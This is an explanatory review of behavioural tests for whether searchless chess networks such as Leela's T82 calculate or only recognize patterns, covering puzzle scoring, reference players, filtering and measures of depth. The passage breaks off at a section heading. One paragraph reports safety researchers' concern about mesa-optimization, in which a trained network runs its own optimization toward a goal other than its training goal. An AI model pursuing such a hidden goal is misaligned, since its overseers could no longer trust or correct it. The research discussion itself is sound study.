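# Behavioral tests for telling calculation from pattern recognition in chess networks

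## Recognition, calculation and what a behavioral test can observe

Chess programs traditionally choose moves by search, which means playing out many possible continuations and picking the move that leads to the best outcomes. Some neural networks now choose strong moves without a search program. The network receives a position, performs a fixed amount of arithmetic and returns a move, and the best networks of this kind play at or near grandmaster level. Because nobody wrote down a method for them to follow, it is an open question whether they work out future moves or only recognize what kind of position is on the board. Behavioral tests address this question using only the moves and evaluations that a network returns for positions the experimenter chooses.

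*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) uses a short mating combination as its running example. White moves a knight to g6, checking the black king in the corner on h8. (A square's name gives its file, a to h, and its rank, 1 to 8.) Black's only legal reply is to take the knight with the pawn on h7. That capture opens the h-file, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. Players would call this a mate in two, because White needs two moves to force it, and a forced line, because no reply lets Black escape.

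A player who has often seen a king in the corner with its escape square covered and a rook ready to swing to the h-file can recognize the motif and play the knight to g6 more or less on sight. Someone who has never seen the motif can still find the move by asking what Black can do about the check, noticing that the only answer opens a file, and looking for a piece that can use the file. Chess players call this calculation. *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (p.b., 2024), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, defines it as making moves purely in the mind and evaluating the resulting position. Both players put the knight on g6, so a spectator who sees only that move can't tell which of them calculated.

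Psychologists studied whether human players rely on recognition or calculation before anyone could ask the same of networks. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026), a paper on predicting human moves, summarizes the classical answer as leaning toward recognition. Adriaan de Groot found that masters calculate little more than weaker players do, and William Chase and Herbert Simon (1973) located the master's advantage in perception, in finding the right moves to consider. De Groot still left room for calculation. He divided expert thought into orientation, exploration, investigation and proof, and Carlson pairs the investigation phase with search. In Carlson's own experiment, adding an engine's search results to a network that predicts human moves raised its accuracy on elite online blitz games from 60.1% to 66.1%. The gain was clearest where the most natural-looking move loses to a tactic and the human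 avoided it. Carlson reads this as a sign of human calculation, and it may well be, but a player who recognizes the danger at a glance would avoid the move too.

### The networks and how they learn

A policy network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, while a value network returns the expected result, often as probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Many systems combine the two, using shared layers that feed a policy head and a value head. A single forward pass produces these outputs, with the data going through each layer once, from input to output. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Any calculation of future moves has to happen within those 15 layers, however hard the position is.

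That network, T82, comes from Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, an open-source engine modeled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. In normal use, Leela combines its network with a search algorithm called Monte Carlo tree search. The search follows a line of play from the current position, using the policy to help choose which moves to try. When it reaches a new position, the value head scores it, and that score updates the average for every move along the line. After many runs, Leela plays the move it explored most.

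Searchless play means removing this program and choosing a move from the network's outputs alone. The simplest method is to play the policy's top move, which takes one forward pass. Another is to use a few lines of code to try every legal move, have the value head score each resulting position, and play the move with the best score. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, allow for about 20 passes per position with this second method, and found it stronger. With the policy's top move, their 191-million-parameter Leela network reached a rating of 2374 and solved 93.5% of a set of 10,000 puzzles. With the best-scoring move, it reached 2466 and solved 97.2%. However, a good result with the second method is weaker evidence of what a single pass can do, because the code outside the network has already looked one move ahead.

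Those ratings are Elo ratings, which express playing strength through expected results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a point, is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 100 points gives 64%, and a lead of 200 gives 76%. Monroe and colleagues place weak players around 500 and the strongest humans around 3000, but caution that the figures shift between populations of players. For example, T82's policy is rated above 2600 on Lichess, a popular online chess site, while Jenner, in a 2024 forum post with the same title as the paper, tentatively estimates its rating at about 2400 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation.

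Lichess also publishes a large collection of puzzles, which researchers have used in many of their tests. Each puzzle is a position with a single winning move, and its solution is the principal variation, the line of best play for both sides. The puzzles are meant for human practice, and their tags describe motifs the way humans think of them. A high score therefore shows that a network can handle the kind of tactic that occurs in ordinary games, where motifs repeat.

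How the networks learn complicates matters further. In one method, a conventional engine such as Stockfish, generally considered the strongest, evaluates many positions, and the network learns to match the engine's outputs. The ChessBench transformers, a family of searchless networks from 2024, learned this way. Leela's networks learn from self-play instead. The network plays games against itself using tree search. Its policy head learns to predict how much of the search went to each move, and its value head learns to predict the result of the game. The improved network then guides the search in the next round of games. Monroe and colleagues took their training data from a self-play run that examined 600 positions per move, and T82 learned from the search records of an earlier model.

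Both methods put the results of search into the training data. The network has to reproduce those results in a single pass, but training doesn't specify how. It might compress millions of results into patterns, or it might learn an internal procedure that resembles the search. Either would produce strong play, so playing strength alone can't show which one the network learned.

The answer matters outside chess too. In *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview with Filan (2024), Jenner says that researchers who study catastrophic risks from AI worry about models that search or plan internally, and would like general methods for detecting this. Part of the worry is mesa-optimization, where training produces a network that itself runs an optimization process, possibly toward a different goal from the one in training. Jenner doubts that Leela's network contains general search that someone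 could redirect toward a new goal, and he considers the chess findings only mildly useful for AI safety.

### From motif to search on one position

Pattern recognition means choosing a move based on features of the current position that were associated with good moves in training. In the mating combination, the features might be a king on h8, a queen or bishop that covers g8, and a rook that can reach the h-file. A network that had learned only these features would favor the knight move wherever they occur, including in positions where the combination fails. For example, if Black has a bishop on d2, the rook move to h4 is no longer mate because the bishop can block the check on h6. A black knight on g2 is even worse for White because it can capture the rook on h4.

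Both exceptions come from p.b.'s comments under Jenner's post, which argue for a more refined kind of recognition. A multi-move pattern is a recognized pattern whose features include where pieces can go several moves later. The rook must be able to reach h4, and Black must have no piece that guards h4 or can interpose on the h-file. A network can learn such conditions separately, from training positions where the combination works and others where it doesn't, and can end up right nearly all the time. Information about h4 is then essential to its choice, even though the network has never followed a line of moves to its end. p.b. compares this with human play, saying that in a blitz game they would check the conditions and instantly play the knight to g6, with no need to look ahead.

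Look-ahead means using information about specific future moves to choose the present one, regardless of the mechanism. Jenner told Filan that the team would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network, but settled for this much broader definition. It allows the computation to run in either order. The network might start from the rook mate and work out what has to happen first, or it might start from the knight move and evaluate the likely follow-ups. If the black bishop is on d2, either procedure should find that the bishop can block the check on h6, even if no training game contained that block, because bishop moves and blocked checks are common in other positions.

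Search involves more than look-ahead because it also generates alternative lines, evaluates where they end and compares them. Jenner's post describes a player that would look ahead without searching. It examines a single promising line, finds that the line fails, and then switches to a safe-looking move that it has not examined. With the bishop on d2, such a player would rightly reject the knight sacrifice but might miss a different win elsewhere on the board. A player that searched would have compared the two. In ordinary chess talk, "calculation" covers both look-ahead and search, which is one reason arguments about networks that "calculate" so easily become confused.

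A network may use both recognition and calculation. In the conversation with Filan, Jenner guesses that Leela's network always does some look-ahead, but that this often has little influence on the output because simpler heuristics have already determined the move. Jenner and colleagues claim look-ahead only for certain complex tactical positions. p.b., though skeptical, allows that the network may rely mostly on recognition, with look-ahead helping occasionally. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much each contributes and what the terms mean.

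### A spectrum or a turning point

p.b. holds that look-ahead is a general algorithm which sits on top of two easier skills, predicting plausible moves and assessing positions. Because the same algorithm applies to any input, it generalizes to unusual positions and needs comparatively little data. Multi-move patterns need a great deal of data, since the network has to encounter many versions of each pattern before it has every condition right. From this p.b. infers a turning point. A network that improves by recognition stores more and more knowledge, whereas one that has acquired a search algorithm can do with less, so at some stage of training the stored knowledge should start to give way to the algorithm. Something like this happens in grokking, where a small network that has memorized the answers to a toy task later switches to a rule that covers unseen cases. p.b. doesn't think it happens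 in Leela.

One of the paper's authors, replying to p.b., saw no such point. The author described a continuous range of methods, from a look-up table with one stored answer per position to brute-force tree search with no heuristics. Storage starts to shrink with the first step away from the table, so there is no particular point at which stored knowledge begins to give way. The author illustrated the range with the bishop's block. Suppose that training contained a rook mate on h4 that failed because a bishop could block on h6. One network might learn only that fact and fail if the rook gives check from h3 instead. Another might get every rook mate on the h-file right, and a third every rook mate anywhere. Others might extend the idea to mates by a bishop, or even to a rook that traps a queen. Each network has learned something more general than the one before, and it is hard to name the step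 at which recognition stops and look-ahead begins. The author placed Leela far from both ends of the range, but agreed that most of its parameters probably store knowledge and patterns.

In p.b.'s view, every network in that series is still recognizing patterns, some broad and some narrow. Look-ahead is the ability to follow a line of moves and find out what is there, which gives near certainty even about new combinations. Deep combinations are the most revealing case, because possibilities multiply with each move and practically every deep combination is new. p.b. also pointed out that the argument only requires that some part of the spectrum be plainly recognition and still produce the paper's findings, so it doesn't need a sharp boundary.

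The two discussed a thought experiment in which a network is trained both to choose moves and to announce forced mates, but one motif appears only in the move-choosing examples. p.b. argued that a network relying on recognition would play the combination correctly but fail to announce the mate, because it was never trained to connect the two. A network that looks ahead could follow its own predicted moves to the end and find the mate there. The author expected a network to pass this test anyway when the motif is narrow, because both outputs draw on the same shared layers, so the two would have interpreted a pass differently. The author was less sure about a broad motif such as all back-rank mates (mates against a king that its own pawns hem in on its first rank). The author later admitted to knowing of no experiment for which the two would clearly make different predictions.

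The author seems right that any compression saves some storage, so a decrease in stored knowledge can't show that a network has learned an algorithm. But p.b.'s concern doesn't depend on there being a turning point, and the author's description of the far end of the spectrum suggests how to test for it. At that end, performance depends only on some measure of difficulty, such as the length of the line or the number of replies to consider. At the look-up end, it depends on whether the position occurred in training. An experimenter can hold one of these roughly fixed and vary the other, which gives some evidence of where a network lies on the spectrum even if nobody agrees on where to draw the line.

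### Evidence from outputs alone

Behavioral evidence consists of the moves, move probabilities and evaluations that a network returns for a chosen set of positions. It excludes activations, the intermediate numbers that pass between layers. That rules out the main evidence from Jenner and colleagues, who read and overwrote activations, and from the follow-up *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, which reports that Leela's network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Behavioral evidence includes p.b.'s experiment, which checked whether the network's winning probability rises when it picks the right first move in composed chess problems.

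The experimenter can still run many kinds of test under this restriction. After the knight moves to g6 and the pawn takes it, the experimenter can give the network the resulting position as a new input and see whether it plays the rook move. The move probabilities give more information than the top move alone. If removing the bishop from d2 raised the knight move's probability from 5% to 30%, the network would have responded to the difference even though another move still ranked higher. Two positions like these, which differ only in one small feature that changes the best move, form a minimal pair. The experimenter can also test the network on out-of-distribution positions, which are of a kind absent from the training data or very rare in it, or vary the amount of computation used for each move and record only the output.

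A network that gets the bishop position right may be looking ahead, or it may have learned the bishop as one more condition of a multi-move pattern. The minimal pair distinguishes these explanations only if the exception was missing from the training data, and outsiders can rarely be sure of that when a network has learned from an enormous number of games. p.b. concedes that clear proof that a network lacks look-ahead would require control over its training data or far better tools for inspecting its internals.

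With that reservation, the hypotheses predict different results when other sources of difficulty are held equal. A network that mixes methods should produce results between those in the columns.

| Kind of test | Recognition, including multi-move patterns | Look-ahead along one line | Search over several lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles graded by depth | Success follows how common the motif is; length matters little | Success falls as the forced line gets longer | Success falls with length and with the number of plausible alternatives |
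| Agreement of move, evaluation and follow-up | A correct first move can come with a lukewarm evaluation or a wrong second move | A solved forced win brings a high evaluation and the right follow-up | The same, and the evaluation stays high if one of two winning lines disappears |
| Positions unlike the training data | Large drop | Small drop at equal length | Small drop at equal length and equal branching |
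| Variants and changed goals | Moves that suit ordinary chess persist; adapting takes much retraining | Adapts faster where the pieces move as before | Adapts faster still if the network can apply a new goal to the ends of lines |
| Familiar move is wrong | Plays the familiar move unless training covered the exception | Rejects it, perhaps for a merely safe move | Rejects it and finds the better alternative |
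| More or less computation | Gains soon level off and bear little relation to length | Extra computation helps most on longer lines | Extra computation helps on longer lines and on positions with many alternatives |

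## Setting up the test: the network, the scoring and the comparison players

A puzzle score depends on the network, the code that turns its outputs into a move, the rule for counting a puzzle as solved, and how the experimenter picked the puzzles. Any of the last three can make a network that only recognizes patterns look as if it calculates, or hide real calculation.

### Keeping search out of the player

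Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried several ways of getting a move from the same kind of network, the ChessBench transformers. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position, which gave about 15.3 billion labeled moves. Stockfish scores a move in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), and they converted each score *c* into a win percentage with the formula 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368*c*)). A one-pawn advantage converts to 59% and a three-pawn advantage to 75%. Every forced mate counts as 100%, however long it takes. They then trained networks of 9, 136 and 270 million parameters to predict these percentages.

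To choose a move, the code gives the network the position with each legal move in turn, about 30 in an average position, and records the predicted win percentage. It then plays the move with the highest prediction. The code never changes the board, so in the mating combination from the previous section, the network would receive the original position plus the knight's move to g6. Any calculation of the pawn capture and the rook mate would have to happen inside the network.

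The team also trained a network to evaluate positions and used it like a value head, scoring the position after each legal move. In this setup, the knight is already on g6 when the network receives the position, so only two plies (single moves by one side) of the combination remain. A third version, called behavioral cloning, was trained to output Stockfish's top move directly and needs only one pass.

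Among 9-million-parameter networks, the one that scored each move solved 83.3% of the puzzles, the one that scored each resulting position solved 77.5%, and the one that named the move directly solved 65.7%. The move-scoring network had almost 30 times as many training examples as the others, and a further experiment with equal amounts of data largely confirmed that this, rather than the extra queries, was the main reason for its lead.

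Leela allows a cleaner comparison because its policy and value heads belong to the same network. Ruoss and colleagues tested Leela's T82 network and AlphaZero using each head separately, and also with 400 simulations of tree search per move.

| Player | How it chooses a move | Puzzles solved | Tournament Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChessBench, 9M | One query per legal move | 88.9% | 2025 |
| ChessBench, 136M | One query per legal move | 94.5% | 2259 |
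| ChessBench, 270M | One query per legal move | 95.4% | 2299 |
| AlphaZero, policy | One pass | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero, value | Evaluates every position one move ahead | 82.0% | 1992 |
| AlphaZero with search | 400 simulations | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela T82, policy | One pass | 88.6% | 2292 |
| Leela T82, value | Evaluates every position one move ahead | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela T82 with search | 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |
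| Stockfish 16 | Search, 50 ms per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |
| Stockfish 16 | Search, 1.5 s per position | 100.0% | 2935 |

Looking one move ahead with T82's value head cuts the share of failed puzzles from 11.4% to 4.1%. Some of that improvement may come from the heads having learned to predict different things. The difference is still large enough to matter here, because in both many-query methods ordinary code generates and compares the alternatives. Only the policy's top move comes entirely from the network, so a test for search inside a single pass should use that move.

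The extra queries also require a lot of computation. Monroe and colleagues report that their Leela network uses 7.6 billion arithmetic operations per move when it plays the policy's top choice, and 152 billion when it evaluates every resulting position. The 270-million-parameter ChessBench player uses 427 billion. Players described as "searchless" can therefore differ more than fiftyfold in how much computation they use per move.

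### One player, two ratings

The largest ChessBench player has a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans but 2299 against bots. If both ratings were on one scale, a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against one rated 2299, so the two don't measure the same thing. The player is also rated 2299 in the team's engine tournament, but only because the team set the tournament's scale by assigning this player its rating against bots. Monroe and colleagues anchored their tournament to the same number, so their ratings of 2374 and 2466 depend on it too.

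Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap. Humans tend to resign lost positions, but bots play on, and this network is bad at finishing games. Because every forced mate had the label 100%, it can't tell a mate in three from a mate in five, and it may switch between winning plans until the game is drawn or even lost. The two groups' ratings may also have drifted apart because few humans on Lichess play bots. Finally, a chess master who looked at some of the games noticed occasional tactical mistakes, which bots may punish more reliably.

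Only the last explanation has much to do with calculation, and the evidence for it is anecdotal. The team didn't try to separate the three explanations. For this reason, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for searchless networks. They point out that online ratings are well above over-the-board ratings, and that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, which give a human opponent hours to think.

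A search engine, Stockfish, also chose some of the moves behind the Lichess ratings. The team added a rule, reasonable for a playing program, to stop the network from playing aimlessly in won positions. When the network scores all of its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agrees, the player makes whichever of the five Stockfish rates highest.

### What counts as solving a puzzle

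First-move scoring counts a puzzle as solved when the network finds the first move of the solution. Full-line scoring, which Ruoss and colleagues used, requires the network to find all of the solver's moves. After each correct move, the code plays the opponent's reply from the solution and gives the network the new position.

Full-line scoring makes lucky guesses much rarer. A random mover with a 5% chance of finding each move would solve a three-move puzzle about once in 8,000 attempts. But a longer line also gives a network more chances to make a mistake. Miłosz and colleagues tested BT4, a 191-million-parameter Leela network, on 100,000 puzzles that contained 231,739 positions for the solver. It chose a wrong move in 3.0% of the positions but failed 6.15% of the puzzles. Full-line accuracy therefore falls as puzzles get longer even if the error rate per move stays constant, and this decline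 could be mistaken for a limit on look-ahead.

A network can solve a puzzle's full line without having foreseen it, because it receives each later position as a new input with less left to find. If any move needs look-ahead, it is the first. The later moves show whether the network can carry out what it started. It makes sense to report both the first-move score and the full-line score, and to compare puzzles of different lengths on the first move alone.

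Lichess guarantees a unique solution only for the solver's first move, so requiring an exact match with the published line can mark a network wrong for choosing another mate later on. This is a particular risk for the ChessBench transformers, which learned to value all mates equally. Miłosz and colleagues give credit for any equally fast mate. This rule seems to make little difference overall on the 10,000-puzzle set released with ChessBench. With it, they report 93.52% for BT4, while Monroe and colleagues, who followed the original scoring almost exactly, report 93.5% for what appears to be the same network. The rule could matter more in a set containing only mates.

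A stricter measure is the probability that the network would play the whole solution if it chose its moves at random according to its own policy. For a solution with moves *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, this is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives each move in its position:

*p** = π(*a*₁) × π(*a*₂) × … × π(*a*ₘ)

Where several moves win, their probabilities are added. Miłosz and colleagues describe an endgame in which only one of 24 legal moves is mate. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 68.7% and another check 26.6%. Top-move scoring counts this as a success, while *p** also reflects how much probability the network gave to other moves.

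To summarize *p** over many puzzles, the team uses the geometric mean, which drops sharply when a network gives any solution almost no chance. Three solutions with probabilities of 0.9, 0.899 and 0.001 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of only 0.093. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. The team trained one version of BT4 further with a reward for spreading probability over many moves. Its top moves solved 94.9% of the 100,000 puzzles, against 93.85% for the original. But it gave the solutions much lower probabilities, so its geometric mean was 0.222, compared with 0.660 for the original.

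Top-move accuracy measures whether the network would play the solution, and *p** measures how strongly it prefers that move. The probability is more useful for minimal pairs, because the top move may be the same in both positions. Training on search records makes a policy spread its probability across moves, so a low *p** doesn't mean that the network failed to find the win.

The experimenter must also decide whether to supply the game history. The ChessBench transformers receive only the current position, with almost no information about how it arose. BT4 receives the current position and the seven before it. If earlier positions are missing, the code for Monroe and colleagues' networks fills the gap with copies of the earliest one available. In the middle of a game this input is odd, because nothing on the board has moved for several turns.

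The move history may also give the network a clue. A Lichess puzzle begins just after the opponent's move, which is often the mistake that allows the combination, and a network that receives the history can tell which piece just moved. Miłosz and colleagues supplied the true history for their mate puzzles. Edited or composed positions have no true history, so results on them aren't directly comparable with results on ordinary puzzles. A simple precaution is to run the ordinary puzzles again without the history and see how much the score changes.

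### How many puzzles are enough

A network's accuracy *p* on a sample of *n* puzzles has a 95% margin of error of roughly ±1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Miłosz and colleagues report that for networks of this strength, the margin is about ±0.45 percentage points on 10,000 puzzles and about ±0.15 on 100,000. They built the larger set because their networks differed by only a few tenths of a point.

Most tests in the following sections split the puzzles into groups, which widens the margin of error. With 1,000 puzzles in a group and accuracy near 60%, the margin is about ±3 points. Detecting differences of about a point among ten groups therefore takes far more puzzles than measuring the overall score.

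Giving two players the same puzzles makes the comparison more precise, because only the puzzles that one solves and the other fails affect the difference between their scores. In one of Miłosz and colleagues' comparisons, a retrained network solved 1,405 puzzles that the original failed and failed 383 that the original solved, a net gain of 1.02 percentage points. The margin of error, calculated from those puzzles, is about ±0.08 points, less than half of what it would be if each network had been given its own random set.

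These margins cover only the chance involved in choosing puzzles. When Monroe and colleagues reran the ChessBench players on the same 10,000 puzzles, the largest scored 94.2% instead of 95.4%, and the smallest 86.2% instead of 88.9%. Since the puzzles were the same, something else in the two set-ups must have differed, and the gap is bigger than many of the effects researchers hope to measure. It is safer to run all players through the same code than to take scores from another paper.

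### Choosing reference players

An accuracy of 90% is little evidence of how a network chooses its moves unless we compare it with the scores of players whose methods we know. The lowest baseline is a player that picks legal moves at random. It finds the first move 5.5% of the time on the puzzles used in *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models*, discussed below.

A player that follows a simple rule is a more demanding comparison than one that moves at random. It might give mate if it can, otherwise make the check or capture that wins the most material, and otherwise move at random. Many puzzle solutions begin with a check or a capture, so this player could do well without recognizing any motif or looking past its own move. A network's lead over this player would therefore be a better sign of skill than its lead over random play. Researchers could also report results separately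 for the puzzles that the rule solves.

A one-move rule can be a strong comparison player. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested an image-generating network on 1,000 Connect Four positions in which neither side had an immediate win or threat. In these positions, the paper's one-move rule plays the most central open column. The rule preserved the value of the position, keeping wins won and draws drawn, 60.4% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the network under its standard settings. The network's advantage would have looked much larger if the comparison player had chosen its moves at random.

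A weaker network of the same family shows which puzzles can be solved with fewer parameters. The smallest ChessBench transformer, with 9 million parameters, solves 88.9% of the puzzles, while the largest, with 270 million, solves 95.4%. Differences between larger networks therefore come from the harder puzzles that remain.

Engines are at the other end of the range. Stockfish solved nearly every puzzle in Ruoss and colleagues' test, but they limited its time rather than its depth, so its results can help check the solutions but can't show how far ahead a puzzle requires a player to look. Limiting an engine's depth gives a rough measure of that look-ahead, for example when an engine restricted to three plies fails a puzzle that one restricted to seven solves. The limit can't be too high, though, because at depth 12 Stockfish's first choice matched the puzzle answer in 99.8% of the positions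 that Razlighi and colleagues used. The limit is also only nominal, since modern engines follow forcing lines beyond the stated depth and cut others short.

The last reference player is the same network with search attached. With 400 simulations per move, T82's failure rate drops from 11.4% to 0.4%, and AlphaZero's from 43.9% to 4.4%. A single pass of T82 therefore doesn't replace even this modest search, though it may still include some look-ahead. The comparison is most informative puzzle by puzzle. If search mainly fixes failures on puzzles with long lines, the network probably has trouble following lines that far. If it fixes failures on short and long puzzles alike, rare motifs are the more likely cause.

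### Copying the nearest training position

Comparing the network with these players doesn't test whether it is repeating answers from its training data. Ruoss and colleagues checked for this and found that only 1.33% of their puzzle positions occur in the training set. They conclude that memorization can't explain the results, and suggest that large transformers approximate algorithms and aren't "mere" pattern recognizers. The overlap count doesn't support the second claim, because a network could solve a new position by recognizing a familiar pattern.

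Razlighi and colleagues used a retrieval program as a reference player. Their own model is a general-purpose image editor that they trained further on three million Lichess puzzles. It receives a picture of the board and returns the same picture with the moving piece's square tinted blue and its destination tinted red. It starts from random noise and refines the picture in 20 steps, so it isn't a single-pass player like Leela's policy, but no program explores future positions for it.

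The retrieval program searches the same training data for positions with the same side to move, finds the one that differs from the test position on the fewest squares, and plays the move recorded there. A second version plays the most common move among the 16 nearest positions. To keep the test fair, the team kept all puzzles from the same game together in either the training set or the test set, and removed training puzzles whose starting position appears in the test set. All scores are for the first move only.

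| Player | All 10,000 puzzles | Near training (at most 4 squares differ) | Far from training (13 to 16 squares differ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image model | 56.0% | 61.9% | 50.4% |
| Copy nearest position | 18.6% | 52.9% | 8.7% |
| Most common of 16 nearest | 27.0% | 55.4% | 16.8% |
| Random legal move | 5.5% | – | 4.0% |

The image model is clearly doing more than copying whole boards. Copying scores nearly as well as the model on boards close to the training data, but its score falls sharply on boards further away, while the model loses only about 12 points.

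A network that beats the retrieval program might still be recognizing patterns. The program gives every square equal weight, but a motif usually involves only a handful. In the mating combination, rearranging every pawn and piece on the far side of the board would change perhaps a dozen squares, and the knight move to g6 would still work. A player that had learned the motif would find the move, while the retrieval program would search for a board with similar pawns. The control therefore separates copying from other methods, but it doesn't distinguish recognition from look-ahead. A retrieval program that compared only the squares near the king, or only positions with the same motif, would be harder to beat.

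The team also tested transformed boards. Swapping the colors and turning the board upside down produces an equivalent puzzle, and so does mirroring it from left to right, as long as castling plays no part. A player that understood the position should do equally well on the original and transformed puzzles. On 2,000 puzzles, the color swap raised the image model's accuracy by 1.2 points and mirroring lowered it by 1.9. For the program that copies the nearest position, the color swap raised accuracy by 1.2 points and mirroring lowered it by 4.3.

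These results are very weak evidence of calculation, because a network that copies moves from similar positions would pass the test almost as well. Training sets contain combinations by both colors and on both sides of the board, so a transformed position usually resembles some training positions too. The color swap is even less informative for Leela-style networks. Monroe and colleagues' code always turns the board to the point of view of the side to move, so a color-swapped puzzle produces practically the same input, and the network passes whether it calculates or recognizes patterns. Razlighi and colleagues separated the two much more clearly by changing a single piece so that a different move becomes best, a test covered in the section on familiar moves that are wrong.

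### Keeping only what a weaker network fails

Since small networks solve most puzzles, an experimenter may want to discard the easy ones. Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and dropped all those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. Of the rest, they kept only those that T82 solved, which left 22,500, or 2.5% of the original set. They reasoned that simple heuristics are probably enough for a puzzle that a small network can solve, so the remaining puzzles are more likely to require look-ahead.

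The objection is that the filter selects puzzles that small networks fail to solve, whether or not those puzzles require calculation. A small network has less room to store patterns, so it will fail on rare motifs and on motifs with many exceptions. A larger network may solve those only because it has stored more patterns. If so, the puzzles that pass the filter would be those that require the most pattern knowledge.

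The paper's figures show that the filter changed the kind of puzzle as well as the difficulty. In 83% of the puzzles kept, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the solver's first move, compared with 47% before filtering. This usually means that the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it, as on g6 in the running example. The paper suggests that sacrifices may be especially difficult for the weak network. It also reports stronger evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles than in the others, possibly because T82 treats sacrifices differently or because some of the components identified specialize in them. The findings are therefore better supported for sacrifices than for tactics in general.

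Keeping only the puzzles that T82 solves made sense for a study looking for traces of the correct line inside the network. A behavioral test can't do the same, because the network would score 100% by construction and the test would lose its failures, which are often the most informative results. The weaker network is more useful here as a reference player than as a filter. The experimenter keeps all the puzzles, runs both networks, and checks where the larger one gains most. If the gains are largest on long lines with common motifs, look-ahead becomes more plausible. If they are largest on short lines with rare motifs, stored patterns are the better explanation. In either case, the experimenter should group sacrifices separately.

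### Better at puzzles, worse at chess

Miłosz and colleagues also ran a control that shows how much a puzzle score can change independently of playing strength. They trained BT4 for 2,000 more steps on the solutions to Lichess puzzles, excluding every puzzle in their two larger test sets. Accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on the 100,000 test puzzles, and from 60.0% to 68.0% on puzzles rated 2400 or higher. Both gains were by far the largest in the study.

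The retrained network then played 1,000 games against the original, each choosing its policy's top move. It won 169, drew 101 and lost 730. Its rating in the full tournament fell by about 258 points.

The authors attribute the collapse to the training positions, which came from a fixed outside collection rather than the network's own games. Every puzzle has a winning move, but most ordinary positions don't. A network trained only on puzzles could learn to expect a combination and favor sharp moves. This would help it solve puzzles but lose it material in quiet positions. The team didn't test this explanation, but it fits both results.

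The first table shows a milder version of the same mismatch between puzzle scores and playing strength. T82's policy and the largest ChessBench player have almost the same tournament rating, 2292 and 2299, but T82's policy solves 88.6% of the puzzles and the ChessBench player solves 95.4%. A short course of puzzle training can also give a much weaker network a higher puzzle score, so a higher score isn't reliable evidence of better calculation. The test set should therefore include ordinary positions with no winning tactic, where the tempting sacrifice loses a piece.

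## Grading puzzles by how deep the forced line runs

If a network calculates, longer forced lines should be harder for it, so the simplest test is to sort puzzles by depth and see how accuracy changes. But researchers measure depth in at least five ways, and the same puzzle can count as deep or shallow depending on the measure.

### Five measures of depth

The length of a forced mate is the most exact measure of depth. A mate in *N* takes *N* moves by the solver and *N* − 1 replies, or 2*N* − 1 plies, so the running example is three plies deep and a mate in five is nine. An engine can prove the length, so nobody has to judge who stands better at the end of the line. But most puzzles don't end in mate. In the 10,000-puzzle test set of Razlighi and colleagues, 7,800 end some other way, usually with a win of material.

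Mate length also doesn't measure how many lines there are to check. Suppose a solver considers three moves at every turn. If the opponent never has more than one legal reply, a mate in four contains 3⁴ = 81 lines. A mate in two that starts with a quiet move (neither a check nor a capture) and leaves 20 replies contains 3 × 20 × 3 = 180, so a player that searches would have more lines to check in the shorter mate.

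Solution length, the number of solver's moves in the published line, can be used to grade any kind of puzzle, but the line may stop before or after the point where the reason for the first move becomes clear. One of Razlighi and colleagues' experiments suggests that solution length only loosely tracks the need to look ahead. Besides the image model from the previous section, they trained a video model that draws the coming moves and the resulting boards in sequence. Training it on whole lines instead of only first moves improved first-move accuracy by 14.7 points on puzzles with one solver's move, but by only 6.3 points on puzzles with four or more. If solution length measured how much the future matters to the first move, we would expect a larger improvement on the longer puzzles.

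Required search depth is the shallowest depth at which a chosen engine ranks the solution move first. It applies to any position, but the result depends on the engine. In the running example, an engine that only counts material must search three plies to find what White gains by giving up the knight. An engine that evaluates king safety well might choose the knight move at a shallower depth. An engine can also pick the right move for the wrong reason, such as winning a pawn, and then the puzzle gets too low a grade. Recording the depth from which the engine's choice stops changing would avoid many of these errors.

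The number of plausible alternatives measures a puzzle's width rather than its length. It is the only one of the five measures that directly helps distinguish following one line from comparing several. There is no standard way to count plausible alternatives. Counting all legal moves includes many that nobody would consider. Using the tested network's own policy is also unreliable, because if the network already recognizes the answer, its policy will give little probability to other moves. A weaker network or a shallow engine search gives a more independent count.

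Lichess also rates its puzzles based on people's attempts to solve them, using a relative of the Elo system. As Miłosz and colleagues point out, these ratings order puzzles by human difficulty, not by engine depth. A high rating can come from a long line, many alternatives, a surprising first move or a rare motif. The ratings still predict BT4's failures quite well. The puzzles it solves average 1,429, and those it fails average 2,190. Exceptions include a puzzle rated only 1,096 in which the solver gives up both rooks for the queen. BT4 ranks the correct move fifth, though most people who try the puzzle presumably find it.

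### BT4 on mates in one to five

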